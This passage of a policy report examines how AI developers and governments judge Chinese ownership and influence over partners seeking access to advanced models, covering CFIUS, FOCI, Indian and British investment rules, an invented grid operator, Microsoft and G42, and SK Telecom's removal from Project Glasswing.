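| Anthropic's line: more than 50%, directly or indirectly | Covered by following control, not by multiplying | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's wider test: control through ownership | Covered | Covered if the two act together | Depends on board and veto rights |
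| Chip rule: ultimate parent headquartered in China | Covered | Probably not, since neither is a parent | Unclear |

A lower threshold would resolve some of these puzzles. The 2024 law that forced ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business applied at 20% ownership, adding together the stakes of owners from countries that Congress regards as adversaries. All three partners in the table would exceed that threshold by either method of counting. But so would many companies whose Chinese shareholders have no influence, and a developer that adopted the 20% threshold would have to turn away or investigate more of the foreign companies it wants to protect.

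### Investors behind a fund

Because a fund limited partner normally leaves decisions to the general partner, the size of its stake is a poor guide to its influence. Suppose a Chinese investor supplies 30% of the money in an American fund, and the fund owns 10% of an American AI developer. The investor's economic share of the developer is 0.30 × 0.10, or 3%. No majority-ownership test would cover it. The body that would deal with it is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that reviews foreign investments for security risks. CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. Since 2020 it can also review smaller stakes in businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor obtains at least one of these rights:

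- access to important technical information that the business has not made public;
- a seat on the board, or the right to observe its meetings or nominate a member;
- involvement in substantive decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, beyond voting its shares.

A fund limited partner with none of these rights and no control over the fund is passive, and its stake falls outside CFIUS's powers. The regulations let it sit on the fund's advisory committee under several conditions. A general partner who is not foreign must exclusively manage the fund. Neither the committee nor the investor may approve, veto or otherwise control the fund's investments or its decisions about the companies it owns. The investor also must not be able to unilaterally dismiss, select or set the pay of the general partner, and its committee seat must not give it access to technical information, which does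 not include ordinary financial reports.

In the example, then, the 30% and 3% figures are not enough to determine whether CFIUS can review the Chinese investor's stake. If the investor receives only financial reports and its share of the profits, CFIUS cannot review the stake. If a side agreement lets the investor send an observer to the developer's board meetings, CFIUS can review the stake even though the investor's economic share is still 3%, assuming the developer works with critical technology or another of the covered categories. If the investor can dismiss the general partner by itself, it may control the fund, and CFIUS could then treat the fund's entire 10% as a foreign holding.

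The American approach focuses on how an investor could learn secrets or influence decisions. The Trump administration kept this approach in its February 2025 investment policy, which welcomed passive money from all foreign investors but promised tighter limits on Chinese investment in technology. Its weakness is that an investor can have influence that no contract grants. A general partner who hopes an existing investor will supply 30% of the next fund has a reason to listen to that investor. CFIUS also learns of many deals only if the parties file a notice or its own staff find them.

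India puts more weight on the size of the investor's share. Since April 2020 it has required government approval for any investment from a country that borders it by land, including China, and for any investment whose beneficial owner is in such a country. The 2020 rule did not define a beneficial owner, so a global fund with a little Chinese money could not be sure whether it needed approval. In March 2026 the Indian cabinet approved a clearer test, taken from the country's money-laundering rules. A fund can invest without prior approval if investors from bordering countries hold no more than 10% of it and do not control it, and if the Indian company reports the details. The usual limits for the industry still apply.

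India applies the percentage to the investor's share of the fund, not to its share of the company the fund buys into. If the developer in the example were Indian, the 30% investor would be well over the limit, so the fund would need approval even if the investor had no rights beyond its profits. CFIUS would not intervene in that case. If the investor instead had 5% of the fund and an observer seat on the developer's board, the outcomes would probably be reversed, since CFIUS could review the stake while India might allow it as small and non-controlling. India's test is easier for outsiders to apply, but the American test is closer to the actual danger.

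CFIUS reviews investments in American businesses and does not decide which foreign companies may use a model. A developer can still ask the same questions of a partner that has a fund among its owners. The developer would need to see the fund's agreements to get reliable answers, because the partner's share register will show only the fund's name.

### The Singapore subsidiaries

In July 2026 a Financial Times investigation found that OpenAI and Google were supplying AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both suppliers confirmed this, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. All three parent companies were on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it accuses of working with China's military. Alibaba was asking a US court to remove it from the list and called its inclusion "arbitrary and capricious". The owners were easy to identify without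 tracing a chain of holding companies, because they were among the best-known companies in China.

The sales were lawful because US export controls applied to particular organisations and places, and Singapore was not a restricted place (The News International, *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*, 2026). The 1260H list mainly limits what the Pentagon may buy and does not stop American companies from selling to companies on it. The Affiliates Rule would not have changed this even if it had been in force, because it extends certain Commerce and Treasury lists to subsidiaries, but not the Pentagon's list. The government blocked direct access to a few frontier models, including GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, but it had no general ban on Chinese-owned companies using American AI.

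OpenAI replied that it blocked direct access from mainland China but served some Chinese-owned companies in places where it could enforce its safeguards and watch for misuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it told the newspaper. Google said its terms forbid distillation and conceded that geographic limits do little to stop a determined user. Tencent and Alibaba did not answer the newspaper's questions, and Baidu declined to comment. Anthropic's ownership rule would have excluded all three subsidiaries.

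OpenAI's position has some merit, because a Singapore subsidiary that buys under its own name is easier to monitor than the same company using false accounts, and a blanket ban also shuts out Chinese-owned businesses with no interest in copying the model. But monitoring works only after the customer has started to receive answers. OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* noted that OpenAI had suspended Alibaba-affiliated users in June over suspected illicit use, and that it disclosed this after the Financial Times contacted it. OpenAI suspected distillation and reported it to the US government. The episode is evidence that monitoring can detect suspicious use and that the risk from such customers was real. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that Chinese companies should not have access to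 the most advanced models, wherever they log in.

An ownership rule also has to be enforced. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* summarised reports that Chinese companies had still reached Claude through cloud providers and overseas subsidiaries, a practice Anthropic was trying to stop.

In October OpenAI tightened its policy on intermediaries. From 20 November, services that give other users direct access to its models need its approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). Apps that only use a model for their own features do not need approval. The requirement depends on what a service does with the model rather than who owns the service, though a review could reveal who owns the operator.

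Microsoft's right to sell OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud leaves a larger gap. In June, *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ByteDance was on track to spend $1 billion a year with Microsoft, mostly on OpenAI's models. On 18 November, The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reported talks to add about $500 million, citing two people with knowledge of them. Microsoft does not apply OpenAI's restrictions on Chinese companies, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026). OpenAI had complained to Microsoft that Chinese companies were distilling its models, though the report did not accuse ByteDance of doing so.

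The US House committee on China asked Microsoft for a bipartisan briefing the same day. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called it unacceptable for a company with crucial Pentagon contracts to supply ByteDance with advanced technology (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar: Microsoft Should Not Sell AI to ByteDance*, 2026). A company that OpenAI turns away after tracing its owners may still be able to buy the same models from Microsoft.

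## Judging foreign influence and setting conditions on access

A foreign investor can control a company while owning less than a tenth of it. *Control*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), gives examples of the definition that CFIUS applies. A foreign fund has control if it buys 7% of an American company's voting shares and gains the right to terminate the company's significant contracts. A 9% stake is also enough if it comes with vetoes over important matters, such as dismissing senior executives. But an investor with 13% and one of seven board seats does not have control if its only other rights are standard protections for small shareholders.

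Control here means the power to decide important matters at a company, whether or not the investor uses it. That power can come from shares, board seats, contracts or an informal agreement among investors to act together. It includes power over the company's rules for handling confidential technical information. An investor with that power at a partner company could give itself or others access to whatever a restricted model had found there.

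The US government has two established methods for judging foreign influence. CFIUS reviews foreign investments, and security agencies test companies that handle classified work for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). Neither method was designed for access to AI models, but a developer can borrow from both.

### An invented applicant

Suppose that Varnholm Power, an invented company in a NATO country, runs the electricity grid for 8 million people. It asks an American developer for hosted access to a model that can find software flaws and write exploits, because it wants to test the software in its substations. It has four China ties:

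- A Chinese state-owned utility holds 12% of its shares, appoints one of its nine directors and can veto the dismissal of senior executives.
- A Chinese manufacturer supplied some of its substation equipment and maintains it over a remote connection.
- Fifteen of its 60 software engineers work in Shanghai.
- A Chinese state bank has lent it €400 million, due in 2028.

Varnholm has never broken an American security rule, and a majority-ownership test would not cover it.

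### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Before CFIUS can impose conditions on an investment or refer it to the president, it must analyze the threat, vulnerability and consequence, and include credible evidence of the risk. Threat is the intent and capability of a foreign person to harm US national security. Vulnerability is how far the nature of the American business exposes national security to such harm. Consequence is the damage that could reasonably follow if the foreign person exploited the vulnerability.

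At Varnholm, the threat could come from any of the four China ties or from the Chinese government acting through them. Some capability to do harm is clear, since the Chinese utility's director might read board papers that describe unpatched flaws, and an engineer in Shanghai could log in to the model. The bank would see no results, but it could offer easier loan terms in return for a favour. Intent is much harder to establish, because a state shareholder or an office in Shanghai does not show that anyone plans to misuse the model. CFIUS would need more than that to act, but a developer can refuse Varnholm on suspicion alone.

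The vulnerability lies partly in the developer's service, which produces attack code that the developer can't recall, and partly in Varnholm's own security. The CFIUS definition of vulnerability covers only the American business, so a developer borrowing the method has to assess Varnholm's security as well.

The harm from a leaked exploit depends on who else uses the same substation software. If utilities across Europe and North America run it, one leak could help an attacker cut power in several countries. If Varnholm wrote the software itself, a leak would mostly endanger Varnholm.

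This breakdown is useful because a developer can't change the Chinese government's intentions but can reduce the vulnerability by limiting who logs in, and the consequence by limiting which software Varnholm may test. However, the analysis leaves out the benefits of access, which the developer has to weigh separately. Refusing Varnholm access would leave flaws in a grid that millions of people depend on.

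### The FOCI factors

According to the eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, an American company is under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm its classified work. The power can be indirect and need not have been used. Officials weigh eight factors together, without scores or cut-offs.

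To apply them to Varnholm, a reviewer has to replace "foreign" with "Chinese", because everything about Varnholm is foreign to the United States. The reviewer also has to replace "classified information" with the model and its findings.

| FOCI factor | Varnholm |
|---|---|
| Record of espionage against US targets | None of its own |
| Penalties for transferring technology without permission | None |
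| Compliance with US laws and contracts | Clean |
| Type and sensitivity of the information | High: unpatched flaws and working exploits |
| Source, nature and extent of foreign influence | 12% stake, one director and a veto |
| Security agreements between the governments | Its home country is a US ally |
| Ownership or control by a foreign government | The Chinese state owns the 12% shareholder |
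| Any other means of influence | Remote maintenance, the Shanghai engineers and the bank loan |

The eCFR version of the rules for defence contractors also applies the factors to the governments behind the foreign interests, so China's record of espionage would count against Varnholm even though Varnholm's own record is clean.

Based on these answers, an official would probably find that Varnholm is under FOCI, mainly because of the veto and the state shareholder. A company under FOCI cannot receive classified information until it has protective measures in place. A company that already has access can usually keep it while negotiating those measures in good faith, as long as nothing suggests that the information is at risk. Officials can also grant a narrow exception when the agency that awarded the contract considers the company's access essential. A developer could copy the rule on continued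 access for existing partners whose owners change, and the exception for applicants that run critical services.

### Why neither review would take place

In practice, neither process would apply to Varnholm's request. CFIUS reviews transactions. CustomsMobile's *Transaction* defines these as mergers, acquisitions, investments and a few similar arrangements, including joint ventures and some long leases, and does not list service contracts.

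Even buying technology outright can fall outside the definition, and Varnholm would not own a copy of the model. In an example in CustomsMobile's *Transactions that are covered control transactions*, a foreign company buys only an American company's proprietary software. CFIUS cannot review the purchase as a change of control, because software alone is not a business. CFIUS can review it if the buyer also acquires the customer lists, trademarks and internet presence.

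In another example, reprinted by FindLaw, a foreign company signs an agreement to operate an American toll road for 99 years. The American owner remains responsible for safety and security, monitors the operator and can terminate the agreement if the operator breaks its terms. This is not a transaction either. Applied by analogy to AI access, the example oddly implies that the more closely a developer monitors a partner and the more easily it can cut the partner off, the further their agreement moves from anything CFIUS can review.

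The committee's power to review small stakes does not close this gap, because under FindLaw's *Covered investment* it can review access to technical secrets only when that access comes with an investment. Suppose the developer works with critical technology and Varnholm buys 1% of the company in a deal that includes access to its technical secrets. CFIUS could review that purchase, but not a service contract that gave Varnholm the same secrets without any shares.

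FOCI covers American entities that need classified information, but Varnholm is foreign and the model is not classified. An instruction from the Department of Defense (2024) applies FOCI checks to the beneficial owners of certain contractors and subcontractors, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) explained that the checks are meant to come before the department awards a contract. But those companies sell to the department, whereas Varnholm wants to buy from a developer. If the developer itself does classified work, officials may ask whether income from a large foreign customer gives that customer influence over it. That review would not cover what the customer could do with the model.

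Export controls, or the US administration's unpublished framework for approving partner lists, might still block Varnholm's access. If neither applies, the developer may be the only organisation that examines Varnholm's ties to China.

### The United Kingdom's broader law

British law comes closer to covering an access agreement. Under section 9 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, a person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right that lets them use it, or use it more than before. Assets include ideas, information and techniques with economic value, according to the official notes to *Part 1* of the Act. An asset abroad can also count if someone uses it for activities in the UK or to supply people there, according to Mayer Brown's *Quick Reference Guide* (2022).

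The government has used this power against a technology licence, where no company was changing hands. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the first final order under the Act stopped a buyer from acquiring intellectual property under a licence agreement. The government reasoned that the technology had both civilian and military uses, and that the risk would arise once the buyer had it.

If Varnholm's developer were British, ministers could plausibly argue that hosted access is a right to use the model, and call in the agreement for review. That argument might fail, because a hosted customer receives only the model's answers, whereas a licence gives the buyer the technology. In a review, ministers would consider the asset, the kind of control and the acquirer. The consultancy K2 Integrity compares these factors with the three parts of the CFIUS analysis.

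However, ministers would first have to learn about the agreement. *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, Imperial College London's guide for its researchers, explains that the parties to an asset deal may notify the government but are not required to. The UK therefore has a power that the United States lacks under CFIUS, but no reliable way to learn of the deals it could apply to.

### Conditions short of refusal

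A developer that does not want to refuse Varnholm or give it unrestricted access can set conditions. The CFIUS risk matrix, a guide by the committee's staff, lists examples such as limits on access to data, separation of protected systems, outside audits and rights of inspection. Under the committee's standard, conditions must be reasonably calculated to work, and officials must be able to verify, monitor and enforce them. A bare promise by Varnholm not to share flaws with its Chinese shareholder would fail that standard because nobody could check it.

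| Condition | Risk it reduces | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Named users: only listed employees may log in | Shared logins and use by staff whom the developer has not vetted | A listed employee can pass on findings or give in to pressure |
| Separate corporate unit with its own staff and network | Directors, shareholders and colleagues seeing the results | The owners may still set the unit's budget and choose its managers |
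| Fixed locations | Use in places where local law could compel the staff | A remote connection can disguise where a user is, and findings can travel |
| Usage limits on volume and on the software tested | Large-scale distillation and attacks on other companies' systems | A few requests may be enough to find one valuable flaw |
| Logging of requests and answers | Misuse that nobody notices or can later prove | Misuse can resemble normal testing, and logs do not show where the answers go |
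| Audit of the partner's security | Careless practice and false reports | The auditor sees a sample, often on a date that the partner knows in advance |
| Duty to report leaks, new owners and government demands | Changes that occur after the developer's first review | The partner may hide a problem, or a government may forbid it to report a demand |
| Right to terminate access | Continued use after a breach | The partner keeps the answers that it already has |

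The FOCI rules are a good guide to how much detail such conditions need. A defence contractor with a foreign parent may have to write an electronic communications plan, with a diagram showing which networks it shares with the parent and which the parent can't reach. The plan also covers remote administration, firewalls and separate email servers. A second plan covers the services that the contractor and its parent provide for each other, and a third covers buildings, since a contractor generally can't share an address with its foreign parent. At Varnholm, a network diagram would show the Chinese manufacturer's maintenance connection, which a reviewer who looked only at the shareholders would miss.

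A workable set of conditions for Varnholm might limit access to twelve named engineers at its headquarters, who would use a separate network and work only on substation software. The board would be told how many flaws they had fixed but not what the flaws were. This would block the easiest ways for the Chinese director and the Shanghai office to reach the model or its findings. The bank could still use its loan, and the shareholder its veto, to put pressure on the executives who supervise the engineers. The quarter of Varnholm's software engineers who work in Shanghai would also be unable to help. Excluding people by nationality, wherever they work, raises separate questions under export controls.

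### From a board resolution to a proxy agreement

The US government has a set of foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI) instruments that take progressively more power from a foreign owner. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Mitigation Agreements* describes when each applies.

- A board resolution is for an owner with too few shares to elect a director, such as a British citizen with 10%. The board names the shareholder, certifies that it can keep the shareholder away from classified information, and renews the certification every year.
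- A security control agreement is for an owner that has a right to a board seat but does not control the company, such as a Danish corporation with 25%. At least one outside director must be an American citizen with a security clearance. The agreement places no limit on the classified information that the company can receive.
- A special security agreement is for an owner that does control the company. The owner can still have directors on the board, but not a majority, and outside directors with clearances monitor its decisions. The company may need a separate government finding before it can receive the most sensitive information, such as top-secret material.
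- A proxy agreement takes away most of the owner's power. Three American citizens with clearances, and with no earlier connection to the company or the owner, cast the owner's votes. The owner's approval is still necessary for a few major steps, such as a merger, a sale of the company's main assets or a bankruptcy filing. The company can receive even the most sensitive information, because the owner no longer manages it.

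A voting trust is nearly the same as a proxy agreement, except that the owner also transfers legal title to its shares. Under every instrument stricter than a board resolution, the company sets up a security committee of its board, reports each year on any breaches, and meets the agency at least once a year.

If Varnholm were American, the Chinese utility's board seat would point to a security control agreement. The veto over dismissals might amount to effective control, and Varnholm would then need a special security agreement even though the utility owns only 12%.

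A developer can't simply copy these instruments, because they depend on American citizens whom the government has cleared and on the threat of losing classified contracts, which may be most of a contractor's business. The shareholders of a foreign power company are unlikely to give up their votes for a cybersecurity tool. Varnholm's board might agree to a resolution that keeps the results from the Chinese director, but this would be weaker than the American standard, under which a resolution is adequate only for owners who have no right to a board seat. A stronger option would be for Varnholm's home government to vet an independent director, who would oversee the engineers using the model.

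### Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and tried to deal with G42's China ties through a private agreement. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

In November 2023 Fortune (2023), drawing on the New York Times, reported that the Biden administration had pressed G42 to cut its ties with Chinese companies such as Huawei, which had supplied G42's technology infrastructure. In December G42 told the Financial Times that it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said, according to Fortune. G42 also announced that it was selling its investments in China, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. In January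 2024 Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House committee on China, still asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on an export blacklist, according to OODA Loop.

Microsoft received a minority stake in G42 and a board seat for its president, Brad Smith (Microsoft, 2024). G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed a binding Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. They consulted both governments while drafting it, but the governments were not parties to it. ThePrint, citing the New York Times, reported that the deal required G42 to remove Chinese equipment and stop using Huawei's telecoms gear. Lim (2024) reported in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* that a White House adviser later praised the investment because it had pushed Huawei out.

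The companies have published little about how anyone checks compliance. In November 2025 Microsoft wrote that the agreement covered cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI and checks on customers. It said it had built "a strong compliance infrastructure" based on industry practice and auditing standards, but it named no outside auditor and gave no results. Microsoft was well placed to notice a breach because it had a seat on G42's board and ran much of G42's computing. But it also had a reason not to investigate closely, since it planned to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029.

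Microsoft needed export licences to ship advanced chips to its data centres in the UAE, which gave the US government its own check. The Biden administration approved the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more, with updated security conditions. Licensing in stages let officials see how the earlier chips were used before they approved more.

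Criticism continued after the deal. According to Middle East Eye, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that US intelligence had learned in 2022 that G42 had supplied technology to Huawei, and that China had used it to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. FDD (2025), a Washington think-tank, identified the missiles as the PL-15 and PL-17. The claim comes from unnamed sources and concerns events before the Microsoft agreement. If true, both FOCI and CFIUS reviewers would consider it as evidence of G42's past conduct, but it would not show that G42 broke its later promises. The minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee also criticised Peng for building close ties with Huawei and other companies associated with China's military.

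The government's checks went beyond licensing. Summarising the Wall Street Journal, the Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation* reports that a former CIA officer, Jonny Gannon, had investigated G42's links with China and later helped Abu Dhabi meet Washington's security demands. American officials may therefore know much more about G42's compliance than the public does.

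In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its export controls on the UAE, temporarily allowing G42 and its subsidiary Core42 to receive advanced chips without a licence. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) quotes a condition requiring both to become American companies by 10 April 2027, while Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* gives 6 April as the day the approval expires.

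Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reported critics' fears that G42 could rent its computing power to Beijing. It was unclear what the United States had received in return, according to Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary inaccurate, and the company argued that the change in the UAE's export status would strengthen AI security, according to Combs (2026) in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*. Combs also reported that in November the UAE joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology. The declaration shows that the Emirati government endorses this aim, but it does not show what G42 has done.

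Becoming an American company would make G42 easier to investigate and punish, but it would not by itself change its owners or chairman. If G42 kept the same owners and sought classified work, it would be the kind of company the FOCI rules are meant for.

### What a reviewer can verify

The most reliable evidence comes from records that the partner doesn't control. With hosted access, the developer's logs show which accounts sent which requests, unless the contract rules out keeping them. Inspectors can check whether a data centre contains Huawei equipment on the day they visit. Share registers and sale contracts can confirm that a company has sold an investment, though the reviewer may still have to find out who controls the buyer.

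The reviewer depends on the partner for much of the rest. A reviewer who inspects one site learns little about equipment elsewhere. Microsoft can observe what G42 runs on Microsoft's cloud, but it has no comparable view of G42's other systems or its executives' private dealings. A developer could confirm that only twelve Varnholm engineers had logged in and test whether their network was separate, but it could not tell whether one of them had described a flaw to a colleague in Shanghai or whether the Chinese bank had asked an executive for a favour.

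The developer can have a vetted security firm run the model on Varnholm's behalf, so that Varnholm could leak only the flaws in its own substation software. Those flaws would be of little use against its grid once it had patched them. More paperwork would not prevent leaks, because a partner willing to leak a flaw would also sign a false statement denying it.

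## SK Telecom: a partner removed over alleged China ties

SK Telecom joined Project Glasswing in early June 2026 and lost its access to Claude Mythos within days, reportedly because the White House asked Anthropic to remove it. Anonymous US officials objected that the carrier had ties to China. SK Telecom denies having such ties and denies being the company the officials meant. Most of the detail comes from the Washington Post, WIRED, and other outlets' summaries of their reports.

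### The sequence of events

- On 15 August 2023 Anthropic announced in *SKT Partnership Announcement* (2023) that SK Telecom had become a commercial partner and strategic investor. The two companies planned to adapt a language model for telecoms work such as customer service. SK Telecom invested $100 million, and by June 2026 it held about 0.3% of Anthropic, according to Ko (2026), in *SK Telecom Moves to Join Anthropic's 'Glasswing' Security Consortium*.
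- Some weeks before mid-June 2026, Anthropic gave the US government a list of 111 organisations, which the government approved. Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 more had access. This account comes from two anonymous White House officials who spoke to the Post, as summarised by 서 (2026), in *앤트로픽 AI 수출통제에 韓 통신사 의혹…통신3사 "연관 없다"*.
- On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new members but declined to name them, Dastin (2026) reported for Reuters. The same day, Ko reported that SK Telecom had revived an earlier, abandoned bid to join. The company said that "nothing has been decided yet".
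- On 4 June SK Telecom announced that it had joined and had early access to Mythos, according to Digital Today.
- Shortly after the expansion, and days before 12 June, the White House asked Anthropic to revoke SK Telecom's access. Anthropic complied immediately, according to Tom's Hardware, which was summarising WIRED.
- On 10 June SK Telecom's chief executive confirmed that the company had recently invested more money in Anthropic, as 안 reported. It isn't clear whether SK Telecom still had access to Mythos by then.
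- On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone.
- On 15 June the Post reported that officials had objected to a South Korean carrier, which it did not name. WIRED then identified the carrier as SK Telecom.

SK Telecom had some reason to expect Washington's approval. According to Ko, the company revived its bid because Korean government bodies had just joined OpenAI's access programme. When Ko asked, an official at OpenAI's Korean office said the US government had "of course" agreed to their joining.

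### The 111 approved names and the 50 that followed

The officials cited by the Post were angry about Anthropic's conduct as well as the carrier. They said Anthropic told them about the extra 50 organisations only after giving those organisations access, then took several days to hand over the names. The administration began reviewing export controls during the delay, according to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*. When officials read the list, they found the Korean carrier on it and concluded that they could not rely on Anthropic to control access to a dangerous model.

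Anthropic gave a friendlier account in its 2 June announcement, which described weeks of collaboration with the government and did not mention separate lists or a late disclosure.

These accounts are partly compatible. The officials agree that Anthropic consulted them about 111 organisations, which could easily have taken several weeks. Anthropic wrote that it had collaborated with the government, but did not claim that the government had approved every member. They disagree over whether Anthropic needed permission for the other 50. Ko wrote that membership had "reportedly" been subject to US approval, but gave no legal basis for this requirement. If the arrangement was informal, Anthropic could have thought it was sharing the first list as a courtesy, and officials could have taken that as a precedent.

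The lists of 111 and 50 probably made up the June expansion, with SK Telecom in the part that the government had not approved. Together they total 161, close to the 150 or so new members that Anthropic announced. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* also describes the 111 as organisations that Anthropic was planning to add. Some Korean summaries describe them as organisations with priority access, which could include the roughly 50 members from April. But the programme would then have had only about 161 members in all, while Anthropic's figures imply about 200.

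The dates are harder to reconcile. SK Telecom said on 2 June that nothing was settled, and Anthropic said the same day that new members still had to meet its security requirements before getting access. If SK Telecom was among 50 organisations that "had already received access" when Anthropic disclosed them, the disclosure probably came after 2 June. The delay over the names, the discovery of the carrier and its removal would then have taken less than ten days in total. Alternatively, Anthropic may have disclosed the 50 earlier, when some of them had a place in the programme but no access yet. That would weaken the officials' complaint that Anthropic had acted first and told them later, at least for SK Telecom.

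### SK Telecom's known links with China

The officials have not said publicly which ties worried them. Tom's Hardware reported the ties described below, drawing on WIRED's report and SK Telecom's filings.

| Link | Size | Possible influence on SK Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in China | About $1.9 million in 2024 | Very little income for Beijing to threaten |
| Staff in China | Seven people in 2024 | Chinese law applies to them, but they matter only if they can reach the model or its findings |
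| UNISK, a joint venture formed in 2004 with the state-owned carrier China Unicom | A remaining holding of about $17 million | A small asset to lose, and a possible channel to a Chinese state company |
| Former stake in China Unicom | About 6.6%, sold in 2009 for $1.3 billion | None today |
| Other companies in SK Group, SK Telecom's parent | Extensive interests in chips, energy and other industries | Potentially strong, but only through the group's management |

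SK Telecom does very little direct business in China. Its Chinese revenue in 2024 was about a fiftieth of what it invested in Anthropic in 2023. Its stake in China Unicom was substantial, since it paid $1 billion in 2006 for the bonds that became those shares, but it gave up the stake 17 years before joining Glasswing.

SK Telecom was the investor in both China Unicom deals. Owning part of a Chinese company gave it some influence there, but gave China Unicom no votes or board seats at SK Telecom. A host government can still pressure a foreign investor by threatening to seize its investment or make it worthless. But a large carrier is unlikely to betray the United States to protect $17 million, particularly when its stake in Anthropic was worth close to 2 trillion won, or more than a billion dollars.

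UNISK could also matter because engineers or managers who work with China Unicom through it might have opportunities to pass on what they know. A reviewer would want to know whether the venture still operates, who sits on its board and whether any of those people work on network security in Seoul, none of which can be determined from its book value.

SK Telecom says it uses no Chinese telecoms equipment, which is often the first concern about a foreign carrier. Of South Korea's three main carriers, LG Uplus is the one with Huawei equipment in both its fixed and mobile networks, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. LG Uplus said it had never applied for access to Mythos.

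### Applying an ownership test and a group test

SK Telecom would almost certainly pass Anthropic's 50% ownership rule, and the published facts do not suggest that it would fail Anthropic's wider test of control. SK Telecom's parent is South Korean, and the officials' complaint, as reported, did not involve a Chinese shareholder. Anthropic therefore appears to have removed a partner that its ownership policy allowed.

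SK Telecom would fail a test that covered the China ties of every company under the same parent, because other SK companies have extensive interests in China. Tom's Hardware attributes the security concern to the parent group for this reason, and The Decoder also cites the group's major Chinese business.

The argument for this test is that a government can put pressure on one of a group's businesses to get what it wants from another. Beijing could, for example, threaten an SK chip factory to get information that only SK Telecom holds. For the threat to work, the group's management would have to give in, persuade people at the carrier to hand over unpatched flaws or run requests for China, and hide this from Anthropic and the Korean authorities. That is possible, and a flaw in widely used telecoms software might be worth the effort. But the same reasoning applies to any multinational with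 a valuable business in China.

Applying a group-wide test to every member would make Glasswing hard to run. Apple, a launch partner, depends heavily on factories in China. American officials may trust Apple more because they have legal power over it, but then the decision would depend on the company's nationality as well as its China ties. A usable group test would need to account for the size of the Chinese business, whether the parent can direct the partner's security team and what the partner could hand over.

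Anthropic could also have restricted SK Telecom's access instead of removing the company. Limiting access to named engineers in South Korea would have affected SK Telecom very little, since it had only seven employees in China. Anthropic could also have kept the results from anyone involved with UNISK. These conditions would not have stopped someone determined to leak the results, but they would have dealt with SK Telecom's direct links with little disruption. Anthropic complied immediately, which left little time to try them.

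### Why Samsung and SK hynix were not reported removed

SK hynix, part of the same group as SK Telecom, makes memory chips at large plants in China, and Samsung also makes chips there. Both chipmakers reportedly gained access to Mythos in the same June expansion. Neither WIRED's report, as summarised by Tom's Hardware, nor the Post's mentioned any request to remove them. If SK Group's Chinese business was the problem, it is odd that officials objected to SK Telecom and not to SK hynix, which has far more business at stake there.

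The explanation may be procedural. If Samsung and SK hynix were among the 111 approved organisations and SK Telecom was among the later 50, officials would have seen and accepted the chipmakers' names in advance. The objection to SK Telecom would then have had much to do with how the White House learned of its inclusion. That would fit the officials' anger over the late disclosure, but it is unclear which list either chipmaker was on.

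The two companies also have bargaining power that SK Telecom lacks. Both are investors in Anthropic, as Kim reported, and both supply memory chips for AI data centres. Neither Anthropic nor the US government would lightly offend them. SK Telecom was a shareholder too, but Anthropic could cut it off without endangering its own hardware supply.

Officials may also see a carrier as more dangerous than a chipmaker. Telephone networks carry people's communications, and carriers around the world use much of the same equipment and software, so the flaws that SK Telecom found could help someone spy on people far from South Korea. China Unicom is in the same industry and would know how to use them. This would be a reasonable basis for treating carriers and chipmakers differently, but the concern is about SK Telecom's line of business, so it would apply in some degree to BT and every other carrier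 in the programme.

The government may have had secret intelligence about SK Telecom, which could justify a decision that looks weak on public evidence, but nothing reported so far suggests that it did. As reported, officials complained about the company's alleged ties to China but did not accuse it of misusing Mythos or passing anything to China.

### SK Telecom's denial

SK Telecom first responded on 16 June, the day after the Post's story appeared in Washington. It said that the anonymous comments were unverified and that it had no links with China. A day later, according to the Korean news site NewsTomato, it flatly denied being the carrier in question. The company also said it had received no formal or informal notice about the matter from the US government and no complaint from Anthropic.

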